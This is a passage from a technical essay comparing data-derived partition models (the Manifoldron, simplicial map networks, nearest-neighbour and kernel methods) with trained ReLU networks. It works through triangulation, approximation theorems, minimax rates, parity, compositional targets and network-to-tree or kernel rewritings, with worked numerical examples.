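None of the weights is negative, so the point is inside the triangle and gets its class. The point (3, 3) has the weights (−1/2, 3/4, 3/4). The weight for the corner (0, 0) is negative, so the point is outside the triangle, beyond the side opposite that corner.

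Wang and colleagues interpret each simplex as an if-then rule and the weights as the importance of each corner to the prediction. The usual nearest-neighbour vote instead counts all neighbours equally. The test doesn't always determine an input's class. Each class has its own triangulation, so if two classes overlap, their envelopes can too, and an input may lie inside both.

An input outside every envelope gets the class of the closest one. To measure this, the program takes the hyperplane w·v + b = 0 through each face of the envelope and computes the input p's distance from it,

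|w·p + b| / |w|,

and keeps the smallest result. This formula gives the distance to the whole hyperplane, which extends forever, and not to the face itself. Let the triangle above belong to class 1, and let class 2 have a triangle with corners (9, 1), (11, 1) and (10, 2). The point (10, 0) is 6 units from the first triangle and 1 unit from the second, so it should go to class 2. But the bottom side of the first triangle lies on the line y = 0, which passes through (10, 0). The formula gives class 1 a distance of 0 and class 2 a distance of 1, and class 1 wins.

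The program uses a search tree to look only at faces near the input, which should prevent the worst of these errors in a large dataset. Measuring the distance to the face itself would remove them.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

For regression, where the labels are numbers, the Manifoldron triangulates and trims all the examples together. It predicts by averaging the labels at a simplex's corners, with the barycentric coordinates as weights. If the corners of the first triangle have the labels 10, 20 and 30, the prediction at (1, 1) is

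1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 30 = 17.5.

The same formula works outside the triangle, where it extends the slope. At (3, 3) it gives −5 + 15 + 22.5 = 32.5.

Inside the triangulated area, this is simplicial interpolation, the piecewise-linear function described earlier for labelled triangles. Statisticians have bounded its prediction error. The Manifoldron adds the trimming and a rule for inputs outside that area.

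That rule has two versions. In the general version, Wang and colleagues average the formula over all the simplices. Because each barycentric coordinate is an affine function of the input, the average is also affine, so this version produces one flat plane for the whole dataset and can't follow a curve. In their experiments, they use only the simplex closest to the input, which avoids this problem.

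The second version had the lowest error of eight models on four of the six formulas tested, which included x² + y² and had 160 training points each. The paper mentions only one exception, x² + y² + z², but its results show the neural network slightly ahead on x² + y² − z² too. The labels contained no noise, which favours a method that reproduces every training label exactly, since with noisy labels it would reproduce the noise.

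### The cost of triangulating

Computing a Delaunay triangulation of n points in D dimensions takes about n steps when the points are spread evenly inside a sphere, and about n to the power D/2 in the worst case, with the exponent rounded up when D is odd. For 1,000 points, the worst case takes about 10⁹ steps in five dimensions and 10¹⁵ in ten. Even when the points are spread evenly, the number of simplices per point rises quickly with the dimension.

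Some datasets have too few points for a full triangulation. Wang and colleagues used one with 1,593 images of handwritten digits, each with 256 pixels. After they set aside 30% for testing, about 110 training images per digit remained. A simplex in 256 dimensions has 257 corners, so no digit has enough training images to form even one simplex.

The Manifoldron's main remedy is feature bagging. The program picks four to seven features at random, builds a small Manifoldron on those features alone, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the class that the small models predict most often. Each triangulation uses at most seven dimensions, and the computer can build several at once.

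Wang and colleagues argue that this also improves accuracy. In high dimensions the distances between examples become nearly equal, so the neighbours used for trimming are less informative. New examples also tend to fall outside the envelope, where the classifier is less reliable.

A rough calculation illustrates the second effect. Suppose a class has 100 training examples with independent, continuous features. A new example can lie inside their convex hull only if it falls between the smallest and largest training values on every feature. The chance of that is 99/101 for one feature, about 90% for five, and about 0.6% for 256. With more than one feature, the chance of lying inside the hull is lower still, because the hull fills only part of the box that these ranges define.

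Voting over subsets of features loses some of the structure that the method was supposed to capture, because each small model uses only a projection of the data. Two linked rings never touch in three dimensions, but their projections onto any plane cross, so two classes shaped like these rings would overlap for a model given only two of the three coordinates. The loss is greater when there are many features. If each small model uses five of 256 pixels, a given pair of pixels appears together in only about one model in 3,300, so a pattern that depends on that pair has almost no influence on the vote.

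The other remedy is to use a distance that takes less computation to find. For an input outside every envelope, the program measures the distance to the envelopes' corners instead of to the hyperplanes through their faces. Wang and colleagues present this as an approximation that worked well in their experiments. In the example with two triangles, it works better than the original formula because the nearest corner to (10, 0) belongs to class 2.

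An input outside the envelopes now gets the class of the nearest training example that lies on an envelope. This is the nearest-neighbour rule with the interior examples left out. The more inputs fall outside, the closer the Manifoldron comes to the simple model it was meant to improve on.

With both remedies and six parallel processes on a desktop processor, training took 31 seconds for a table of 958 tic-tac-toe positions and just over three hours for 5,427 digit images. Prediction was slow for the images. The smaller set of digits took about 14 seconds per image, or nearly two hours for its roughly 478 test images.

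### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the Manifoldron can approximate any boundary between two classes. They assume that the true boundary divides a D-dimensional box into two regions and that the probability density of examples is positive throughout the box. For any chosen limits on the distance between the learned and true boundaries, the total error, and the risk of failure, some number of examples is enough to meet all three.

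The proof covers the box with small balls and draws examples until each ball contains one. Two steps need routine repairs. The proof states an upper bound on the probability of landing in a ball where it needs a lower bound. It also treats the balls one at a time, although all of them have to contain an example at once.

The second repair makes it possible to estimate how much data the theorem calls for. Divide the box into N equal cells and draw n examples evenly from the whole box. The chance that a particular cell stays empty is at most e^(−n/N), so the chance that any cell does is at most N times that. To keep this below 5%, n = N × ln(20N) examples are enough. If each cell is a tenth of the box's width, the numbers are:

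| Features | Cells | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 760 |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 260 billion |

Uneven data need even more, because the emptiest corner of the box decides when the waiting ends.

The theorem assumes positive density everywhere in the box, which is odd for a method named after manifolds. If the data lie on a thin surface, the density is zero almost everywhere else, and the theorem doesn't apply. A version for manifolds would be more useful. Covering a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional box takes hundreds or thousands of cells, depending on the surface's area, while covering the whole box with cells of the same width takes ten billion.

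Such a version would also have to deal with thin data, because the Manifoldron's first step works only if the data have some thickness in every direction. Suppose a class consists of points lying exactly on a circle. Every triangle with its corners on the circle lies inside the disc and touches the circle only at those corners. Unless a new point from the circle coincides with an old one, it is therefore outside every triangle, and the in-or-out test wrongly excludes it from the class.

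Wang and colleagues designed four test cases, each a pair of intertwined shapes in three dimensions, such as a double helix. They gave the shapes thickness by sweeping small circles along a curve. The training points came from circles of radius 0.01 and of 0.04 or 0.05, and the test points from circles of radius 0.02, so the training data surrounded every test point. The Manifoldron made no mistakes in any of the four cases. These results show that it can separate tangled shapes, but only when it is clear where the shapes end.

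The classifier in the theorem also differs from the one in the experiments. The proof removes simplices with corners more than 4r apart, where r is the radius of the balls. The program used in the experiments instead trims them with a limit of 14 neighbours per point. If points are scattered evenly at random, each has on average about 15.5 Delaunay neighbours in three dimensions and about 38 in four. With four to seven features, the limit must therefore delete many simplices in the middle of a solidly filled region, and collecting more data doesn't close the holes. The distance rule handles inputs that fall into a hole.

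That may do little harm to accuracy, because the nearest-neighbour rule has the same kind of guarantee that the theorem gives for the Manifoldron. If every point in the box has a training example within a distance ε, then any input more than ε from the true boundary is closer to its nearest training example than to the boundary. The input and the example therefore lie on the same side and have the same class, so the nearest-neighbour rule makes errors only within ε of the boundary. Any case for preferring the Manifoldron has to rest on how much data it needs, and the theorem does not compare the two methods on that.

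### Turning it into a ReLU network

Their other theorem shows that a ReLU network can match any Manifoldron's output everywhere except on a set of inputs of arbitrarily small volume. The exception is necessary because a classifier's output jumps at a boundary, and a ReLU network can only approximate that jump with a steep slope across a thin strip.

The network in the proof has D + 1 layers, and its width is of the order of D(D + 1)(2ᴰ − 1) units for each simplex. That is 18 units for two features, 930 for five and 112,530 for ten. The total width is this figure multiplied by the number of simplices, including those needed to divide the space outside the envelopes.

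These figures describe one construction and aren't a minimum; a classifier can use a much smaller network. A simplex in D dimensions has D + 1 faces. For each face, two units can form a ramp that is 0 on and beyond the face, rises steeply to 1 just inside it, and then stays at 1. A final unit adds the D + 1 ramps, subtracts D and applies the ReLU. Well inside the simplex, every ramp is 1, so the result is (D + 1) − D = 1. Outside, at least one ramp is 0, so the sum is at most D and the result is 0. This takes 2D + 3 units per simplex, or 23 for ten features.

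The main computational burden is therefore the number of simplices. Wang and colleagues suggest using the conversion to initialize a network's weights or, conversely, transferring a trained network's boundaries into a Manifoldron.

### Simplicial map neural networks

In related work, *Trainable and Explainable Simplicial Map Neural Networks* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023) describes networks with two hidden layers whose weights are calculated directly from a Delaunay triangulation, without training.

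Unlike the Manifoldron, these networks use a single triangulation for all the classes. Each corner has a label, and the network's output at any other point is the average of the corners' labels, weighted by the barycentric coordinates. If (0, 0) and (4, 0) are red and (0, 4) is blue, the output at (1, 1) is three-quarters red and one-quarter blue, and the boundary between the classes crosses the triangle at y = 2. Because the classes share one triangulation, their envelopes can't overlap, and there is no gap between them for a distance rule to fill. A ring of added outer points, labeled "unknown", covers the space around the data.

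Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge two problems that had kept anyone from using these networks in practice. The networks take a lot of computation, because the number of units is proportional to the number of simplices. They also overfit, matching the training data too closely and doing poorly on new data. This happens because they reproduce every training label, so a single wrong label distorts the predictions in all the simplices around it.

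Their solution reintroduces training. They triangulate only a subset of the examples, the support points, and use gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to adjust the label values at those points to fit the whole dataset. A support point's value can then differ from its own label if nearby examples have different labels. They replace the outer ring of "unknown" points with a sphere around the data. They project any input outside the triangulation onto this sphere and form a temporary simplex from the projected point and a nearby outer face.

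With 50 support points and ten classes, such a network has 500 trained values, however many examples there are. Its partition still comes from the data, but these values determine what it predicts in each simplex. Its designers had to give up part of the purely geometric approach to make it generalise. They also brought back a loss to minimise, which may cause the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

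### Admitted weaknesses, and one more

Wang and colleagues list four weaknesses of the Manifoldron, including that it remains slow despite the remedies. It can handle tens of thousands of examples with hundreds of features, but they say that scaling it to ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, is a challenge. It also can't deal with missing values, which are common in tables of real data.

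Outliers are a more basic problem. The triangulation connects every example to others and the trimming tends not to isolate any, so an outlier's simplices stretch the envelope towards it. Because outliers tend to stay connected, the neighbour test seems to be one-sided in practice, keeping an edge if either example is among the other's 14 nearest neighbours. A remote example has 14 nearest neighbours but is unlikely to be among the 14 nearest of any of them, so a test that required each to be among the other's nearest would cut it off.

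Wang and colleagues also admit that the envelopes are sensitive to the number of neighbours. They call this number the Manifoldron's only hyperparameter (a setting the user chooses before training), but they also describe the number of small models in the vote and the number of features each model receives as key settings. On a dataset of voice measurements for detecting Parkinson's disease, accuracy varied with both of these and was best with about five features per model.

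Their list leaves out the effect of units of measurement. Take four points at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The Delaunay triangulation of these points joins the left and right points. If the vertical coordinate is recorded in units four times as large, the last two points become (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and the triangulation joins the top and bottom points instead, even though the objects are the same. The lists of nearest neighbours and the trimming change in the same way. Putting all the features on a common scale makes the result independent of the units, but it also treats every feature as equally important. A network can learn during training to stretch a useful feature and ignore a useless one, while the Manifoldron uses the coordinates as given.

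## The case that learned features matter more than the partition

Training a network adjusts the coordinates in which it compares inputs. On the second view, this feature learning is why networks do well, and the shape of the partition hardly matters. Networks and models built on data-derived partitions can both approximate any reasonable boundary, so the dispute is about how many examples each needs. As Berzal points out, approximation theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters or that the model will do well on new data.

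### One example for every variation

The best-known version of the argument concerns kernel machines. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux considered models whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|v − p|²/σ²), which is 1 when the input v equals the training example p and falls to nearly 0 a few widths σ away. Each example therefore affects the output only for nearby inputs.

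A sum of k Gaussians of equal width in one variable can change sign at most 2k times. The same limit applies along any straight line through a space with many inputs, because the model along that line is again a sum of equal-width Gaussians in one variable. If some line crosses the true boundary m times, the model needs at least m/2 Gaussians, and at least that many examples. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) illustrates this with a sine-curve boundary that a line crosses 19 times. Learning it takes at least 10 Gaussians, although a sine curve has only a few parameters.

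Similar reasoning applies to the partitions in the earlier sections. A straight line passes through a convex cell in a single segment. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives one label per cell, so a line that crosses the decision boundary m times must pass through at least m + 1 cells, which requires at least m + 1 training examples. In a triangulation with interpolated labels, the output is linear along the line within each simplex, so the line crosses the boundary at most once per simplex.

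A ReLU network's regions are subject to the same limit, but the network doesn't need a separate unit for each region. It can produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth using about k layers of two units each. The sawtooth's graph crosses the height 1/2 twice per tooth, so a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2ᵏ examples to match it. For k = 10, that is at least 1,024 examples, compared with roughly 20 units for the network.

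Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that if most of the data lie far from the wavy boundary, a straight line could be accurate enough, and two Gaussians can produce one.

### Parity

Bengio and colleagues' strongest example is parity. The input is a list of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, so flipping any bit changes the label. They prove that a sum of equal-width Gaussians centred on such inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to label every input correctly. For 20 bits that is 524,288, or half of all possible inputs.

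A decision tree needs even more pieces. Any leaf reached without checking every bit contains inputs with both labels, so a correct tree for 20 bits needs 1,048,576 leaves, one for each input. *Decision trees do not generalize to new variations* (Bengio, Delalleau and Simard, 2010) argues more generally that a tree needs an example in each leaf to predict sensibly there, so it can't handle variations missing from its training data.

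The nearest-neighbour rule does worse than guessing on 20-bit parity. Suppose it has stored a random half of the inputs. Any new input has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and all of them have the opposite label. The chance that none of the 20 is stored is about one in a million, so the rule gets nearly every new input wrong.

A ReLU network can compute the same function with one layer of 20 units. Let s be the number of ones. The output

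1 − 2 max(0, s) + 4 max(0, s − 1) − 4 max(0, s − 2) + …

is 1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd. Each unit's boundary is a flat cut across the whole cube of inputs. The cut at s = 10, for instance, passes through all 184,756 inputs with exactly ten ones, and the network bends its output at every one of them with a single unit. A local method has to deal with these inputs separately because they are scattered over the cube.

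This advantage comes from placing boundaries freely and has little to do with the Gaussian shape. Bengio and colleagues note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough to represent the parity of d bits if their centres don't have to be possible inputs. For 20 bits, dropping that requirement reduces the number of Gaussians needed from 524,288 to 21. This is a very direct comparison of data-derived and parametric placement, although it covers only what the models can represent, not what they would learn.

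Forests fall between trees and networks. Twenty trees that each split once, on a different bit, have just 40 leaves in total, but together their splits put each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs in its own box. The forest's output is still a sum of separate effects, one for each bit, so the values in the boxes can't vary independently and the forest can't compute parity either.

### How much data smoothness requires

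Parity is unusually hard for local methods because neighbouring inputs always have different labels. A fairer test uses a function whose value at one input helps predict its value at nearby inputs. A function f is Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| is at most λ|u − v| for some constant λ, which limits how steep it can be.

Suppose there are n noisy examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, and the model predicts by averaging the k nearest. Averaging reduces the squared error from noise to about 1/k. The neighbours lie at a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so the squared error from using inputs that aren't quite the right one is about (k/n)^(2/d). A larger k reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance when k is about n^(2/(2+d)), and the total squared error is then of the order of

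n^(−2/(2+d)).

This is the minimax rate. Kpotufe (2011) proves in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* that no method can have a faster rate for every Lipschitz function. At this rate, halving the squared error takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as much data. The table also shows how wide a "local" neighbourhood must be to contain 1% of the data. Bengio and colleagues use this calculation to explain the problem.

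| Inputs | Side of a cube holding 1% of the data (whole range = 1) | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.63 | 64 times |
| 20 | 0.79 | 2,048 times |
| 100 | 0.95 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times |

With 20 inputs, the 1% of the data nearest a given point spans most of the range of every input. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

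Steeper functions need more data. Kpotufe's lower bound is proportional to (λᵈ/n)^(2/(2+d)), where λ is the steepness, so when λ doubles, n has to grow by a factor of 2ᵈ to keep the bound the same. Doubling the number of teeth in a sawtooth of fixed height doubles its steepness, which with one input takes twice the data. With ten inputs, a function that is twice as steep can take 1,024 times as much.

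None of this favours networks yet, because a minimax rate applies to every method. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) states that without further assumptions, regression with deep networks "is not immune to the curse of dimensionality". Learned features can help only if real problems have structure beyond smoothness.

### Targets built from simple steps

The assumption that does favour networks is that the target is a composition of simpler functions. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, which appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020, considers targets of the form

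f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

where the steps are applied from right to left. Each output of step i depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness βᵢ. (A Lipschitz function has smoothness 1, and higher values mean that more derivatives exist.) Up to logarithmic factors, a suitable ReLU network has the slowest of the rates

n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)),

one for each step. Here βᵢ* is βᵢ multiplied by the smoothness of every later step that is rougher than Lipschitz. The number of inputs has disappeared from the exponent, and in its place is the number of variables that a single step combines.

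Suppose the target function combines its 20 inputs two at a time, using Lipschitz functions, until one number remains. Then every tᵢ is 2 and every βᵢ is 1, so halving the error takes 4 times as much data, the same as for a Lipschitz function of two inputs. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 20 inputs, it takes 2,048 times as much data.

Schmidt-Hieber also shows that wavelet estimators, which add up localised bumps from a fixed list, can't exploit this structure. He takes targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable. If h is Lipschitz, the network's error falls at the rate n^(−2/3) for any number of inputs d, while the wavelet estimator's error falls no faster than n^(−2/(2+d)).

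Parity is a function of this kind, where h is a zigzag function of the sum of the input's coordinates, and the gap has the same cause. Inputs with the same sum lie on a flat slice that extends across the cube. Once a network has found the direction in which the output varies, it can use every example in a slice to estimate h, whereas a local method can use only those near the new input, a tiny part of the slice.

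Ordinary training may not meet the theorem's conditions. Most of the network's parameters must be exactly zero, and the number of nonzero parameters must match the smoothness of the target and the amount of data. Training must also bring the error on the training data close to the lowest that such a network can reach. Schmidt-Hieber proves that this second condition is necessary, because when the gap from that minimum is larger, it determines the network's error on new data. He leaves open how large the gap is for gradient descent. He also only conjectures that the problems on which networks do well have this compositional structure.

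Some evidence suggests that the gap between theory and training matters. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Liang and colleagues that the solutions where gradient descent can stably settle also suffer from a curse of dimensionality.

### Why fixed features fall short

Wavelets are one example of a wider limitation. A linear estimator predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Nearest-neighbour averaging with a fixed k is a linear estimator, and so is interpolation on a triangulation, where the weights are the barycentric coordinates. The Manifoldron's regression version is therefore a linear estimator too. Banerjee and Sarkar report that Parhi and Nowak found a class of functions that shallow ReLU networks can estimate at close to the best possible rate if training penalises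 large network weights. For these functions, every linear estimator suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

A counting argument shows how such a separation can arise. Suppose each input has 100 random bits and the label, 1 or −1, is the parity of three of them. There are 161,700 possible triples, and the labels for different triples are uncorrelated.

With n training inputs, everything a linear estimator can predict is a combination of n fixed functions, one per example. Those n functions have to serve all 161,700 possible targets. Because the targets are uncorrelated, the shares of them that n functions can capture add up to at most n. On average over the triples, the squared error is therefore at least

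1 − n/161,700,

where always predicting 0 would have an error of 1. With 1,000 examples, the estimator removes less than 1% of the error. To remove half of it, the estimator needs more than 80,000 examples.

A method that can search for the relevant bits could in principle learn the rule much sooner, from 30 examples. A wrong triple matches each example's label with probability 1/2, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong triple still fits is about 1 in 6,600.

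However, gradient descent does this search poorly. The target affects the gradient only through correlations with the labels, and the same counting applies to them. On average over the triples, the squared signal is at most 1/161,700 of its possible size. If the label can depend on any subset of the 100 bits, the fraction falls to about 10⁻³⁰, and random variation in the data hides the signal completely. Networks can represent all of these functions, but gradient descent can't find most of them from an ordinary random start. So parity on many bits, the usual example against local methods, doesn't show that trained networks would do better. Patterns that involve only a few of many inputs are better evidence.

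The argument doesn't separate all networks from all other methods either. A very wide network trained so that its weights barely move from their random starting values behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, so the same lower bound applies to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a theorem about this "lazy" regime may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning. The bound doesn't apply to a kernel method that learns its metric from the labels, because such a method isn't a linear estimator.

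### When the data have few dimensions of their own

The main defense of local methods is that the number of inputs overstates the difficulty. The loop of turntable photographs, for example, has only one dimension. Bengio and his co-authors conceded from the start that for data on a smooth manifold, the difficulty depends on the manifold's dimension.

Kpotufe proved this for nearest-neighbour regression. He defines the local dimension at an input as d if doubling the radius of a ball around it multiplies the share of data inside by about 2ᵈ. This definition covers manifolds, as well as data in which each example has at most d non-zero coordinates. The error at each input depends on the local dimension there. For the turntable, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data, regardless of how many pixels the photographs have.

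The method doesn't have to estimate the dimension. Kpotufe's rule for choosing k adds neighbours until the squared distance to the farthest one exceeds the remaining noise, which is roughly 1/k. The rule nearly achieves the minimax rate at every input, even if the dimension varies from place to place. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar result for data on a manifold, with guarantees that hold for all inputs at once.

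Networks can take advantage of low-dimensional data too, as Banerjee and Sarkar note in their review of earlier work. In some of those results, however, the designer has to know the dimension to choose the right class of networks, while the nearest-neighbour rule adapts without that knowledge.

Local methods can also concentrate on the difficult parts of a function. Banerjee and Sarkar took 1,000 noisy observations of a curve that oscillates quickly at one end and slowly at the other. A network with 16 hidden units, trained on all the data, flattened the fast oscillations. They then trained a separate five-unit network for each new input, on only that input's five nearest neighbours, and the median squared error fell from 0.023 to 0.003. The setup favours the local method, because a single layer of 16 units can produce at most 17 straight pieces. Banerjee and Sarkar argue that a larger network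 would overfit the smooth part.

This reply is weak because low-dimensional data and a low-dimensional target are different things. Adding 19 random, irrelevant measurements to each turntable photograph leaves the target unchanged but gives the data 20 dimensions. Halving a nearest-neighbour model's error then takes 2,048 times as much data, instead of 2.8 times. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, the irrelevant measurements don't affect the exponent, because no step of the target uses them. A data-derived partition in raw coordinates therefore needs inputs that someone has already chosen well.

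### Interpolation that improves with dimension

High dimension helps triangulations in one respect. In *Overfitting or Perfect Fitting?* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and Mitra showed that the damage from reproducing noisy labels shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows.

The reason is that a prediction averages the labels at d + 1 corners. For a point chosen evenly at random inside a simplex, the square of each barycentric coordinate averages 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)). If the noise at each corner is independent with the same variance, the noise in the prediction has on average

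(d + 1) × 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)) = 2/(d + 2)

times that variance. This is a half for two inputs and one eleventh for 20. The nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 copies a single label, so it keeps all of the noise.

Their theorem requires the following:

- The inputs are spread uniformly over a convex polytope with full dimension (and a technical condition on its corners).
- The triangulation is Delaunay.
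- The true function and the variance of the noise both change smoothly from place to place.

As n grows with d fixed, the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true function is then at most 2/(d + 2) times the average noise variance. With two classes, the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by a fraction that shrinks exponentially with d. This stronger result also requires that the more likely class always lead by some fixed margin, that the class probabilities change smoothly except at the boundary, and that the boundary have finite area.

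For any fixed d, the bound stays above zero even in the limit, whereas a nearest-neighbour average with a growing k approaches the true function. More importantly, the bound for finite n has extra terms for the size of the simplices and for inputs that fall outside the triangulation. Those terms vanish only as the data fill the polytope, which takes exponentially more data as d grows. The theorem also assumes full-dimensional data, so it can't be combined with Kpotufe's result to avoid this exponential growth.

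### Test points outside the hull

When there are many features, collecting more data does little to bring new inputs inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose the data have d independent, normally distributed features. If a new point v lies in the hull, at least one training point must reach as far as v does in v's direction. The chance that a given training point does so is at most 2^(−d/2)/2, so the chance that at least one of n points does is at most n times that. With 100 features and a million examples, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull is below one in two billion. An even chance would require at least 10¹⁵ examples.

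Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that real data behave similarly. They found that test images from standard collections almost never lie in the hull of the training images. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't help, they explained, because whether new points fall in the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curved manifold can extend into many dimensions. This is why new points on a circle fall outside every triangle, although a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

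A point can lie outside the hull and still be easy to predict. With 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, a new point on the circle is outside their hull by at most five millionths of the radius, and almost any sensible rule would handle it. Networks often classify test images outside the hull correctly, which is why Balestriero and his co-authors reject interpolation as an explanation of how networks generalise. The finding is more damaging for a triangulation, because its predictions then depend almost entirely on the rule for outside points, and the guarantee about averaging over corners no longer applies.

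The Manifoldron's feature bagging keeps more new inputs inside the region covered by the training data, but it can miss a pattern completely. If the label is the parity of eight random bits, it is statistically independent of any seven of them, so a small model that uses at most seven features can't predict it better than chance.

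## The case that the two kinds of model are not distinct

Some researchers doubt that trained networks and models built on stored examples are distinct, though both positions so far treat them as rivals. They can rewrite a trained network as a decision tree, as a network with only three hidden layers or, approximately, as a kernel machine that compares each input with the training examples. Others have built models that keep the whole training set and use trained weights to determine which examples are alike.

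### A network rewritten as a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that a neural network, including a convolutional one, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already given an algorithm for the conversion, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) later formally proved the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks.

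The tree checks one unit at a time. For the four-unit network from the beginning, the root tests whether x > 0, the next level tests whether y > 0, and the third tests whether x + y > 1. The fourth level tests whether h₄ is on, and that test depends on the earlier answers. After the pattern 100, the test is x > 1/2, and after 110, it is x + y > 1/2. Without the impossible branches, the tree has 12 splits and 13 leaves. Each leaf is one activation region and holds that region's affine function.

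The drawback is that the tree can be huge. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that the tree's depth equals the number of units in the network. A network with N units could therefore give a tree with 2ᴺ leaves. Removing the impossible branches leaves one leaf per activation region, which can still be an enormous number. Gaines and Bi's trained networks with 64 units and five inputs would become trees with about 5 million leaves. Villani and McBurney acknowledge that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge, and Aytekin claims computational savings only for small networks.

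The resulting tree also differs from the trees that people normally fit to data. Its splits test a weighted sum of many inputs, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) points out, while an ordinary tree tests one input at a time. For the parity of 20 bits, an ordinary tree needs more than a million leaves, but the 20-unit network becomes a tree with only 21, because all its units depend only on the number of ones.

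Networks and ordinary trees also learn differently. In an ordinary tree the leaf values are independent parameters, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) notes, and the fitting procedure estimates each from the examples in that leaf. In a network rewritten as a tree, the leaves share parameters. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that for a related type of network, this sharing lets M units represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Most leaves of a rewritten network contain no training examples, and their functions come from weights fitted to examples in other leaves. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to expect networks and random forests to make similar predictions on new data.

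### A network rewritten as a shallow one

Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, reduce any ReLU network to three hidden layers, using what amounts to a lookup table:

- The first layer passes on the input and checks every linear inequality that bounds a region. A unit outputs 0 if the input satisfies its inequality.
- The second layer has one unit per region, which adds up the violations of that region's inequalities. It outputs 0 only if the input is in the region.
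- The third layer computes every region's affine function and subtracts infinity times the violation. Only the function for the correct region survives.

The weights have to be infinite because an input can violate a region's inequalities by an arbitrarily small amount, and a large finite weight wouldn't always cancel that region's function. Taken literally, the construction also fails on the boundaries between regions. An input exactly on a shared face violates neither region's inequalities, so neither function is cancelled and the output is twice what it should be. This affects only a set of zero volume.

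For the four-unit example, the three layers have 22, 17 and 26 units. In general, the third layer needs two units per region for each output, so the shallow network can be exponentially larger than the original. Villani and Schoots find the regions by searching through the possible activation patterns. In their tests on small random networks, the running time grew exponentially with the number of units, and the search took around 100 seconds with 5 units in the first layer and 6 in the second. They acknowledge that gradient descent can't fine-tune the infinite weights.

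A later theorem by Bakaev and colleagues makes the reduction in depth less striking, because it needs at most three hidden layers for up to ten inputs and uses only finite weights. Neither result implies that training a shallow network would find the same function. Both constructions are made without the training data, so rewriting a network as a shallow one brings it no closer to a partition drawn from data.

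### A network rewritten as a kernel machine

The kernel version does bring the training data back. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the standard form of a kernel machine,

y(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b,

where K measures similarity to each training example xᵢ, and the aᵢ and b are learned numbers.

His argument follows a small step of gradient descent. Let ∇y(x) be the list of numbers saying how much the output at x would change if each weight changed slightly. An example that the model gets wrong moves the weights along ∇y(xᵢ), in proportion to the derivative L′ᵢ of its loss. The effect on the output at some other input x is proportional to the dot product

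Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ).

This is the tangent kernel at time t. Take the one-weight model y = wx, for which ∇y(x) = x. If the output at the training input 2 is too low by 1, under a loss of half the squared error, a step of size ε raises the output there by 4ε. It raises the output at x = 3 by 6ε. Adding up the effects of all the examples over the whole of training gives

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

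where y₀ is the untrained model. Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over training, and takes aᵢ to be the average of −L′ᵢ weighted by the tangent kernel. The equation then has the form of a kernel machine.

However, that average depends on x, so the coefficients change with the input, as Domingos concedes in a remark after the proof. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition of a kernel machine, which requires coefficients that don't depend on the input. Domingos also offers a version in which all the coefficients are −1 and the loss derivative moves inside the kernel. That "kernel" uses the error on xᵢ but not the error on x, so it generally lacks the symmetry that the standard definition also requires. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) conclude in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that only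 the model's rate of change during training is exactly a kernel machine.

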